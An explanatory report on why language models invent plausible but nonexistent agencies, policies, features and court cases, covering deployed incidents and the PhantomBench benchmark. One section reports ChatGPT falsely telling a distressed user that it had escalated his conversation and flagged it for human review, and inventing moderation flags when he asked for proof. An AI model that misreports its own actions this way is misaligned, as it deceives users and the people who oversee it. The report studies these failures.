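# Why language models invent plausible institutions, services and procedures

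## What counts as inventing an entity

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. People ask the assistants which agency handles a claim, which number to ring, or which form to send. Sometimes the reply names an agency, helpline or form that does not exist and describes how to use it.

An *invented entity* is a named thing (an agency, service, law, product or procedure) that a model treats as real but that does not exist. An *attribute error* is a false statement about something that does exist. According to the US Social Security Administration's *SSA's First Field Office*, the agency opened its first local office in Austin, Texas, on October 14, 1936. A model that dates the opening to 1938 has made an attribute error, while one that explains how to file an appeal with the "Austin Benefits Reconciliation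 Office" has invented an entity. No such office exists, so no date, address or appeal procedure given for it could be correct.

The two kinds of error also need different repairs. Changing 1938 to 1936 makes the sentence true, but no change of date can fix a sentence about the Reconciliation Office. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) sorts errors partly on this basis. An editor can fix an "Entity" error by swapping one entity for another, but has to delete an "Invented" error. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) add a category for made-up claims about real things, such as a quotation that nobody can trace, and keep it separate from "Fabricated Entity". Such a claim, if false, is an attribute error. Errors about procedures can be of either kind. If a model gives the wrong closing time for the real Austin office, that is an attribute error. If it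 tells a claimant to request the office's "Expedited Hardship Review" and the office has no such review, the review is an invented entity, even though the office is real.

Researchers usually call all of this "hallucination", but they disagree about what the word means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Some writers prefer "confabulation", partly because, as *Confabulation* (2024) explains, it does not imply that a program has sensations. But many papers use the two words interchangeably, and those that define "confabulation" define it differently.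 Kim and colleagues use it for a confident error that persists however the user rephrases the question, instructs the model or changes the sampling settings. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, uses it for answers with content that an on-topic answer would not contain, and his examples include invented institutions. A model that gives 1938 for the Austin office under every phrasing is confabulating by Kim's definition but making a factual error by Marín's. Because neither word reliably separates the fake office from the wrong date, this report calls the first an "invented entity" and the second an "attribute error", and uses "hallucination" only when a source does.

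### How a model writes a name

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of one-step predictions:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

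In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. In *post-training*, they turn the model into an assistant, typically by training it to imitate sample answers and rewarding it for answers that graders prefer.

Neither stage requires a register of things that exist. Everything a model has learned about the Austin office comes from sentences about it, which made some continuations more likely than others. In the same way, the model assigns a fairly high probability to "Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office", even if nobody ever wrote those words in that order, because each word plausibly follows the ones before it.

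A model consists of stacked layers. At each token position it carries a vector, a long list of numbers, that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream*. At the last token of a name, it can hold whatever the layers have so far retrieved about the whole name, so it is a natural place to look for signs of recognition.

### Known, unknown and nonexistent

A name may refer to a real thing the model can recall facts about, a real thing it can recall nothing about, or something that doesn't exist. An *unknown entity* is a name the model can recall no facts about, whether or not the thing exists. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) applies a similar test to real entities by asking the model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director.

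The Social Security Administration has more than 1,300 field offices. A model may well have facts about the one in Austin, because histories mention it, and none about an office in a small county town. For the small-town office, it has only the words in the name and some general knowledge of what such offices do, which is also all it has for the Benefits Reconciliation Office. If a model could recall nothing about a supposed European capital, that would be good evidence that the capital doesn't exist, because people write about European capitals all the time. Recalling nothing about a local office is normal and proves very little. The training text rarely settles the question either, because, as *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) points out, writers rarely state what is not the case. Hardly anyone has had reason to write that Austin lacks a Benefits Reconciliation Office.

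In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether the internal activity of four Polish models distinguishes famous, obscure and fabricated names. The study used 42 names of each kind in every domain and measured how concentrated the activity was at the end of a question such as "Who is X?". A separation score of 1 means that this measure ranks every pair from two groups correctly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. Among athletes, the score was 0.97 to 1.00 for famous versus obscure real names, but only 0.70 to 0.82 for obscure real names versus fabricated ones, or 0.82 to 0.91 with a classifier trained for the purpose.

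So obscure and fabricated names do differ inside these models. Brzezinka suggests that the remaining gap may largely reflect the strings themselves, such as slightly unnatural word forms, though partial familiarity could also contribute. A signal like that would probably help little with the Reconciliation Office, because every word in the name is ordinary. The models also made almost no use of whatever signal they had. In 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or fabricated names, they declined twice and hedged once.

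Results from other models support this. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, compared how often eight models abstained when asked about nonexistent concepts, rare real ones (at most 15 occurrences in a web-scale body of text) and common ones (at least 500). Across combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates for nonexistent concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare concepts, but at only 0.306 with those for common concepts. Researchers also have trouble distinguishing names a model has never seen from names it has rarely seen. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses made-up names because outsiders cannot establish whether an obscure real name was in a model's training text, but adds that nobody can guarantee the made-up names were absent either.

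The line between known and unknown entities is also less sharp than three categories suggest. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka ranked 1,200 real Polish people and places by Wikipedia page views. For the largest Bielik model, correct answers rose from 6% in the least-viewed tenth to 68% in the most-viewed. Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model, answered only 16% correctly even in the most-viewed tenth, yet its internal activity still separated real names from fabricated ones. A model's internal activity can evidently distinguish a real name even when the model produces almost no correct information about it.

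### Holding back, and holding back too much

*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that the thing is unfamiliar or may not exist. "I don't recognise that office, and it may not exist" is a sound reply for both the small-town office and the Reconciliation Office, so the model doesn't need to work out which of the two it is dealing with.

*Over-refusal* is declining to answer a question about something real that the model could have answered. It affects how to interpret a *fabrication rate*, the share of questions about nonexistent things that a model answers as if they were real, because a model that declined every question would score zero. Jung and Gonen found that the three models that abstained most on nonexistent concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on existing ones. Over-refusal can be hard to identify. Google's Gemma-4-12B refused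 questions about seven of Brzezinka's 42 famous Polish athletes, mostly those whose names registered as less familiar inside the model. It may not have known some of the seven, in which case refusing was correct.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) proposes a less specific but true answer as an option between a full answer and silence. For example, a person who half-recognises the name Allan Peiper can truthfully say "a cyclist" or "an Australian". The paper tested models whose entire pretraining text is searchable. A simple classifier reading the models' internal vectors could tell real names from made-up ones that appeared rarely or never in that text. The models still strongly preferred specific completions when a correct generic one was available. Generic answers work for real things that a model barely knows, but not for an invented office, because calling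 it "a government office in Austin" is still false.

### Names in the question, names in the answer

A *supplied name* is a nonexistent name that the user's question already contains. A *volunteered name* is one that the model itself introduces.

Supplied names work through *presupposition*, which is what a sentence takes for granted. "When was the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office founded?" presupposes that the office exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) includes names and definite descriptions, such as "the King of France", among the many expressions that carry presuppositions. Presuppositions are distinctive because they usually survive when a statement becomes a question or a denial. Both "It's the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" presuppose that there is a knave, though only the first is an accusation.

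Philosophers have disagreed about sentences that refer to something that doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false because it falsely claims that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that a sentence like this can lack a truth value. On either view, no date answers the question about the Reconciliation Office. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* proposes denying the question's presupposition, because "there is no such office" explains why the question has no answer.

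People often accept that something exists because a speaker mentions it. If a stranger mentions her sister, a listener doesn't ask for proof that the sister exists. Linguists call this habit accommodation. Text prediction also favors accepting what a question assumes, because in most writing a question about when an office opened is followed by a date. Jung and Gonen found that models often correctly answered that a concept did not exist when asked whether it did, then described it when a question assumed that it existed.

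False presuppositions can also concern real things. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) uses false presuppositions about well-known politicians, so a model that accepts one makes an attribute error about a real person.

Answers are easy to mark when the question supplies the invented name. *HalluLens* (2025) asks about nonexistent animals, plants, businesses and brands with natural-sounding names, and counts any information a model gives about them as hallucination. When the model volunteers names, someone has to check each one. Volunteered names also arise differently. A supplied name is complete in the input before the model writes anything, so a sign of unfamiliarity in the residual stream could in principle change the answer. When a user asks who can help with an overpayment notice, there is no name to recognise until the model has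 written one, and by then the most likely next tokens describe it.

One kind can lead to the other. Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 3 12B for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", an event they had made up. The model placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and added that people also knew it as the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

### Names that follow a formula

The Social Security Administration's *History Quizzes* refers to the 1936 office as "The Austin Social Security Office". The name consists of a place, a function and the word "Office", and replacing only the function produces the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office. Festivals, conferences and elections are named similarly. Jung and Gonen split these names into a recurring pattern ("International Music Competition") and a specific item ("Geneva"), then recombine the parts to make their test names. Two fluent English speakers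 found the test names about as plausible as rare real ones, though less specific.

Names of procedures also follow formulas, sometimes official ones. *Naming your service*, the British government's guidance on naming public services, recommends names that describe a task, use the words that users use, and are verbs rather than nouns. "Apply for a carer's travel grant" would satisfy those rules whether or not any department offered such a grant. The guidance is meant to help people find a service by searching for what they need to do, but it also means that a model can turn that need into a convincing name for a service that doesn't exist.

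A formulaic name also suggests part of its own description. Anyone can say roughly what a benefits reconciliation office would do and fill in the rest with official vocabulary, whereas nobody could guess a person's life from an unfamiliar surname. Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory. In one example, the answer about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, includes a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65. Both rules are fictitious but use only ordinary terms from financial regulation.

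Real administrative decisions are less predictable. Austin got its office through a bargain with the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, whose home town it was. The Social Security Administration opened its second office in Nome, Alaska, although anyone going by plausibility alone would have picked Chicago.

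## Invented services, policies and authorities in deployed assistants

A chatbot that the Alaska Court System was developing to help people settle a dead relative's estate also invented a plausible institution. When the team tested it with the question "Where do I get legal help?", it recommended the alumni network of a law school in Alaska. The answer was plausible because nearly every American state has a law school, but Alaska doesn't. The question named no institution, so the chatbot introduced the school itself. The team wanted the chatbot to rely only on the court's own documents, but one member told NBC News in January 2026 that they had trouble with hallucinations whichever model they used (the AI Incident Database reproduces the story).

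The Alaskan team caught the invented law school during testing. Elsewhere, inventions reached customers, tourists, the police and the courts before anyone noticed. These incidents show what assistants invent and what people then do with it, but not how often it happens. An invention becomes known only when somebody notices it and makes it public, and nobody counts the answers without inventions.

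### A policy that explained a bug

In April 2025, the code editor Cursor began logging some users out when they switched computers. One of them asked customer support why, and an AI system signing as "Sam" replied that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, had no such policy.

The user had asked about logouts, and the assistant volunteered the policy. The policy had no proper name, but it resembles the "Expedited Hardship Review" at the real Austin office because it was an invented rule attributed to a real company.

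The question still shaped the answer, because asking why Cursor logs people out presupposes a reason. In this case there was one. According to a Register story quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the cause was apparently a race condition (a fault that depends on which of several operations finishes first), which created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Anysphere's staff were still investigating when the story broke, so the bot almost certainly had no information about the fault, and the only sound reply at that point was that support didn't know. But many software companies limit the number of devices on a subscription, so a device limit sounded like a likely explanation.

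The user posted about the exchange on the discussion sites Hacker News and Reddit. The news spread quickly, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, then wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy. The company refunded the user who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies in its support email.

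According to a New York Times summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, the bot alerted several customers to the change, so it apparently gave the same rule to more than one person. Customers who compared their emails would have found that they agreed, which most people would take as a sign that the rule was real.

### A feature that the company then built

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In the first half of 2025, its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. Soundslice couldn't read tablature and, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* notes, had never advertised that it could.

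Adrian Holovaty, one of the site's developers, was mystified by the screenshots for weeks. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes how he found the explanation when he tried ChatGPT himself and was told to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it. ChatGPT probably mentioned the feature unprompted, since people had little reason to ask about a tablature importer that Soundslice had never offered. In an interview cited by PC Gamer, Holovaty estimated that five to ten such screenshots arrived each day for a month or two.

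He could work this out only because the failed uploads left a record. Someone who searches a menu for an invented feature and gives up leaves nothing in an error log. The figure of five to ten a day therefore includes only people who got as far as an upload, and ChatGPT may have given the same instructions to many more. Programmers are a little better off when a model names a nonexistent software package, because the installation usually fails.

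Soundslice decided to build the importer. Holovaty was glad to add something useful but felt forced into it by misinformation. Once the importer existed, ChatGPT's instructions were correct. Whether something counts as invented can therefore depend on the date, and a model that learned nothing about Soundslice after early 2025 could now describe the importer correctly by accident.

### A hot spring to fill a list

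In July 2025 the website Tasmania Tours published an article on the seven best hot spring experiences in Tasmania. It listed "Weldborough Hot Springs", describing it as a tranquil haven and a favourite with hikers. Weldborough, a former tin-mining village in the northeast of the island, has no hot springs. Its river, the Weld, is cold enough that people prospecting there for sapphires and tin wear wetsuits.

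The website's owner said that he had outsourced marketing to a third party that used AI, and that the article went up without his usual review while he was abroad. Neither he nor the contractor has published the prompt. Saueurs (2026), in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, points out that the article's list included the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, but also Liaweenee, which it described as the coldest place in Australia. This suggests that the model ran out of real hot springs to list. If the prompt asked for seven, it presupposed that Tasmania had seven worth visiting, and the model filled the gap by adding "Hot Springs" to the name of a real village, Weldborough. In that case, Weldborough Hot Springs is a volunteered name, because the model supplied it to reach the number the user asked for.

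Kristy Probert, who owns the village hotel, began getting questions about the springs in September. She told Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, that she was soon taking about five calls a day, with two or three people arriving in person. One group of 24 had detoured there during a trip from the mainland. The company deleted the article around the time the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and other outlets reported on it. Until then, a chatbot with web search could have found the article and repeated its claims, as chatbots did with a disease that researchers had made up and planted online.

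Travel cases also show that invented entities aren't always more dangerous than wrong details about real ones. Saueurs describes two tourists in Peru who paid about €140 to reach a rural road on their way to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist. A local guide overheard and stopped them. Two others climbed a mountain in Japan, relying on the hours ChatGPT gave for a real ropeway. The hours were wrong, an attribute error, and the pair were stuck at the top in the dark. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher, told Ralphs that, according to research, 90 percent of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes, but that figure seems to include attribute errors as well as invented places.

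### A report that nobody received

A ChatGPT user can't inspect what happens inside OpenAI the way a tourist can find out about a hot spring by going there.

In 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. When he realised the chatbot had been feeding a delusion, he asked it to report the problem to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". It later described multiple "critical flags" and said the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed the whole exchange that October. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the conversation had not been escalated, flagged or marked for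 review.

Brooks's request assumed that ChatGPT could file a report, but ChatGPT added the flags and the severity grade itself. Brooks was suspicious enough to ask for proof. According to Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*, ChatGPT replied by describing an automatic "critical internal system-level moderation flag" and a second, manual one. It probably invented these further details because people who ask about the progress of a report normally get a status update.

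OpenAI has a system that flags problematic conversations, but ChatGPT had no access to it and could not start a human review. ChatGPT had invented a procedure that connected the chat window to a real department, which made it hard to rule out even for an expert. Adler had spent four years at the company and understood that ChatGPT lacked this ability, but its replies were so insistent that he began to doubt himself and asked OpenAI, which confirmed that he was right.

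Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times. Their replies were mostly generic, and some offered advice about personalisation settings, so the imaginary channel must have seemed more responsive to him.

### Records that someone can look up

Court citations and archive references let readers find the original document, so invented ones should be easy to expose, though this depends on how complete the records are.

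In December 2025 (Library Learning Space, 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned people who use its archives about references from chatbots. The ICRC's *Important notice* lists invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, gives two examples, the "Journal of International Relief" and the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". Either could pass for a real humanitarian publication. The notice attributes the problem to tools that always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. That is too strong, since the models Jung and Gonen tested sometimes abstained.

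The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of those questions cite things that don't exist, though the estimate doesn't count them separately. An invented journal is fairly easy to rule out, because a real one would appear in other libraries' catalogues. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, told Vergano that proving a unique record doesn't exist is much harder. A single letter may sit in a box whose contents nobody has listed in detail. In its notice, the Red Cross gives other innocent reasons for a failed search, such as an incomplete citation or a document held by another institution, and asks readers not to conclude that it is withholding something.

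A user may also copy the name of a repository that a model invented into an email to an archivist or a question for another chatbot. The archivist or chatbot then receives the name from a person, who seems to have seen it somewhere.

Court decisions are much easier to check, because courts number them and databases index them, yet the best-known example of an invented authority is a court decision. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.", supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The airline and the court are real, but the decision is not. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Judge Castel discussed the invented cases by name in his 2023 ruling on sanctions and attached a copy of one as an appendix, so even a full text doesn't prove that a decision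 is real.

The publicity didn't stop lawyers from doing it again. In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI, filed a brief with more than 40 faulty citations, including names of nonexistent cases, according to freeCodeCamp (2026). The opposing lawyers caught them. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes a lawyer in Oregon who had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs over AI-generated errors, and another who told Nebraska's highest court that he hadn't used AI at all, which the judges didn't believe.

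Courts are the one setting where somebody keeps a running count of such errors. Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of cases in which a judge has written that a party submitted fabricated or inaccurate AI-generated material. It grew from around 700 cases in January 2026 to 1,633 in June. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* separates citations to nonexistent cases from citations to real cases with misstated holdings, and Charlotin's database includes both. The total also rises when more lawyers use AI, or when more judges check and write about what they find. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers drafted with AI and filed without a false citation, so the total can't show how often models invent cases.

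### A match that never took place

Before Aston Villa's home game against Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025, West Midlands Police in England wrote an intelligence assessment that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. No such match had taken place. Newspapers report every match between major football clubs, so the lack of any report is close to proof that a match didn't happen. The assessment contributed to a decision to ban Maccabi's supporters from the Villa game, though Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes the false claim as only part of the justification.

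Craig Guildford, the chief constable, first told members of parliament that his force didn't use AI. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that he later apologised and explained that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Commsrisk adds that when a questioner asked whether the information came from Google's AI results, they were assured that it came from a basic Google search. The error emerged in an inquiry that the government had commissioned from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. By the time of its interim letter, HMICFRS had received some 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews about the force's assessment, which included the match. A quick check of West Ham's past fixtures would have shown that the match never happened. Copilot probably introduced the match without being asked about it, because officers had no reason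 to name a fixture that didn't exist.

Guildford's admission is unusually useful evidence, because in many public cases nobody has established that a model wrote the text. In August 2026 a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, examined US government funding notices for programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices used seven footnotes to support a requirement to teach "body literacy". According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs found that two of the cited papers didn't exist. Three others named real authors but the wrong journals, and their titles resembled those of articles the same authors had published elsewhere. The first two are invented entities. The other three are nearer to attribute errors, since correcting the title and journal would lead to a real article, although in these cases the article didn't support the claim. Cooper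 called this pattern a hallmark of AI-generated citations, which is an inference from the notices' appearance.

It is reasonable to infer from an invented case or expert that AI was used, but this isn't proof, because people can make them up too. According to the New York bar's article, lawyers were misdescribing real cases long before AI, but a person is less likely than a model to make up a case from nothing. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that the site News-USA Today had quoted several nonexistent members of its staff, including "Sarah Chen" and "Javier Morales". After the group tried to contact the site, another article quoted a nonexistent executive director. In the complaint, which appears among Techdirt's *Hallucinations* posts, the group says it suspects AI but allows that the site may not have used it.

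### Air Canada's bereavement fares

The most-cited chatbot ruling concerns an error that is hard to classify. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the lower rate by submitting a Ticket Refund Application form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and claimed the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

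PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy Air Canada's chatbot described "fabricated", treating it as an invented procedure rather than a misdescription of a real one. This view has some merit. A claim after travel, with its own form and deadline, sounds like a separate procedure, and changing the 90-day deadline would not make it real, because Air Canada had no window of any length for such claims.

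In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal considered whether the airline had misrepresented "the procedure for claiming bereavement fares", which assumes that a procedure existed. The fares were real, and Moffatt filled out the refund form. Changing when a customer has to apply would correct the chatbot's answer. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the page that stated the true condition.

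On balance, this looks more like an attribute error. The chatbot identified a real policy but attached a false condition to it, and anyone who looked up the policy would have found the correct version. A Cursor customer who tried to look up the one-device rule would have found nothing. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because one could also describe the Cursor reply as a false statement about a real subscription, and correct "one device" to "any number". That reading is weaker because the reply presented the limit as a security measure and used it to explain the logouts, so removing the limit also removes the security measure and the explanation.

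The tribunal did not need to decide any of this. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. A misleading statement creates the same liability whether or not the thing it describes exists. The difference between misstating a real policy and inventing one matters more to an engineer, because a chatbot that quotes the bereavement page will get the condition right, but there is no page for it to quote saying that Cursor has no device policy.

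It isn't certain that the chatbot used a language model. Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots chose from answers prewritten by staff, and according to the ruling, Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its system. When Moffatt complained in February 2023, a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, which sounds more like a plan to edit a stored answer than to change a language model.

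## Testing models on made-up names: PhantomBench

Researchers can't tell from public incidents how often models treat nonexistent things as real, but they can measure this by asking models about made-up names and counting every answer, including those in which the model abstains. Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench to do this with 62,411 made-up names. Every question contains the made-up name, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often models invent names themselves.

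### Building the names

Jung and Gonen started from lists of real names in 17 categories. Twelve are categories of entities, meaning particular events, works and places. The other five contain terms from medicine, science and law.

One of the made-up entities is a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". To produce it, a program counted the two- and three-word sequences in a list of real conference names. "Methods in" is common, as in "Computational Methods in Systems Biology", so the program stored it as a pattern. It stored "Intelligent Human", which is rarer, as a specific item. It then attached randomly chosen items to each pattern, next to a preposition or article if the pattern began or ended with one. Because "Methods in" ends with a preposition, "Intelligent Human" went after it.

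Terms have less regular patterns, so they needed a different method. The program replaced half the words in a real term, sometimes with words from other terms and sometimes with new words spliced together from two old ones. For example, it joined the start of "enteric" to the end of "macromolecule" to get "entermolecule", then substituted that for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". It also produced "levamisole dermatitis" and the legal term "reversion nullius".

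Jung and Gonen then searched for every candidate, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, academic papers, books and code. They discarded any name that had a match. Of 109,573 candidates, 31,001 appeared in Dolma, 5,549 of them more than 1,000 times. Shuffling the parts of real names therefore produced a name already in use more than a quarter of the time, which helps explain why an invented name can look so ordinary. "Methods in Intelligent Human" had no match, so they kept it. After limiting each entity pattern to 20 names, they had 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

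PhantomBench uses four kinds of question, each in several wordings. One kind asks whether a named thing exists, for example "Is 'Methods in Intelligent Human' a real event?" The other three presuppose that it exists and ask what it is or means, when it happened or emerged, and where. When asked about "Methods in Intelligent Human", Google's Gemma 3 12B answered as if the conference were real.

Because there were so many answers to mark, Jung and Gonen used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. It classed an answer as an abstention if the tested model denied that the thing exists, expressed doubt, asked for context or openly answered about something else. The fabrication rate is the share of answers not classed as abstentions. Four people also marked 120 of the answers, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

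### Whether it exists, and what it means

Jung and Gonen ran the full benchmark on six small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On average, the models treated a made-up thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, 33.4% when asked what it meant, 22.0% when asked about dates and 28.7% when asked about places.

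Gemma 3 makes these averages much higher. Across all four kinds of question, it fabricated 73.3% of the time, compared with 33.9% for Mistral, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 and 7.3% for Llama. Without Gemma 3, the averages fall to about 10% for existence and 23% for meaning, so the difference between the two doesn't depend on that model.

The higher figure matters more to someone using an assistant. A person who has heard of the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office is likely to ask how to appeal to it, which takes its existence for granted. Asking first whether the office exists would usually get a better answer, although even when asked that, Gemma 3 accepted 46% of the made-up names.

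Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama accepted 10.0% of the names when asked whether they were real, but answered only 1.4% of the questions about dates, which presuppose existence just as much as questions about meaning do. Jung and Gonen suggest that the form of the answer matters too. A date has to be specific, while many descriptions could plausibly fit a name. Models did fabricate more when asked about a term's origin, uses or related concepts than when asked for its date or place. A name like "levamisole dermatitis" also indicates much of its own meaning (a skin inflammation involving the drug levamisole), but not when anyone first identified it.

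### Bigger, newer and more specialised models

One might expect these failures to disappear as models improve. To find out, Jung and Gonen tested more models on smaller samples. Their sample of 1,200 entities produced these fabrication rates, in percent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
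| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |

Among the Qwen 3 models, fabrication generally fell as size rose from 1.7B to 14B, then jumped at 32B. The 32B model did worse than the 1.7B one on dates and places. Llama shows a similar jump from 8B to 70B, but those two models come from different releases, so size may not be the cause. A larger model may be better at filling in the details of a conference or election that never happened because it has learned more about what real ones are usually like, though Jung and Gonen didn't test this explanation.

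Newer models weren't reliably better either. Gemini 3.6 Flash fabricated more than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four kinds of question about entities, and on three of the four about terms. Averaged over both samples, the fabrication rate rose from about 16% to 21%. When asked what a made-up term meant, Gemini 3.5 Flash explained it 37% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 42%. Gemma 3 12B did far worse than Gemma 2 9B, which averaged 16.5% on the full benchmark.

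GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the widest gap between questions. On the low reasoning setting, it accepted fewer than one in twenty made-up entities as real when asked whether they existed, but it supplied a location for four out of five when asked where they took place.

Both reasoning models fabricated much more than most of the others. This agrees with AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions, but PhantomBench compared unrelated models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to reason. The results also don't show that longer reasoning helps. On questions about where a term came from, GPT-OSS fabricated 73% of the time at the low reasoning setting and 44% at the medium one. But Jung and Gonen calculated the medium rate only from finished answers, and the model finished just a quarter of them before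 hitting the length limit. The unfinished answers could easily have changed the result. At the high setting, it finished so few that they reported no rate.

Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, fabricated on 47% of made-up medical terms, against 90% for the general model. BioMistral 7B, also medical, did worse than the Mistral model it came from, at 76% against 67%. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, treated made-up legal terms as real 90% of the time, against 64% for its general counterpart. Llama 3.1 8B, the most cautious of the six core models, also had trouble with legal terms. It accepted 28% of the made-up ones when asked whether they existed, but only 1.6% of the made-up festivals. On this evidence, lawyers would be wrong to trust a legal model more than a general one.

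### Rare names get similar treatment

A model's abstention rate on made-up names tracks its rate on rare real ones, with the correlation of 0.777 mentioned earlier. Jung and Gonen also compared how the models abstained. They sorted abstentions into five types: admitting uncertainty, suggesting that the user meant something else, asking for context, guessing from the parts of the name, and declining to give the requested detail while still assuming that the thing exists. They then measured how different the mix of types was for two groups of names:

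$$\text{distance}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left|p_k-q_k\right|$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of type $k$ in each group. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no types in common. The median distance across eight models was 0.09 between made-up and rare names and 0.43 between made-up and common names.

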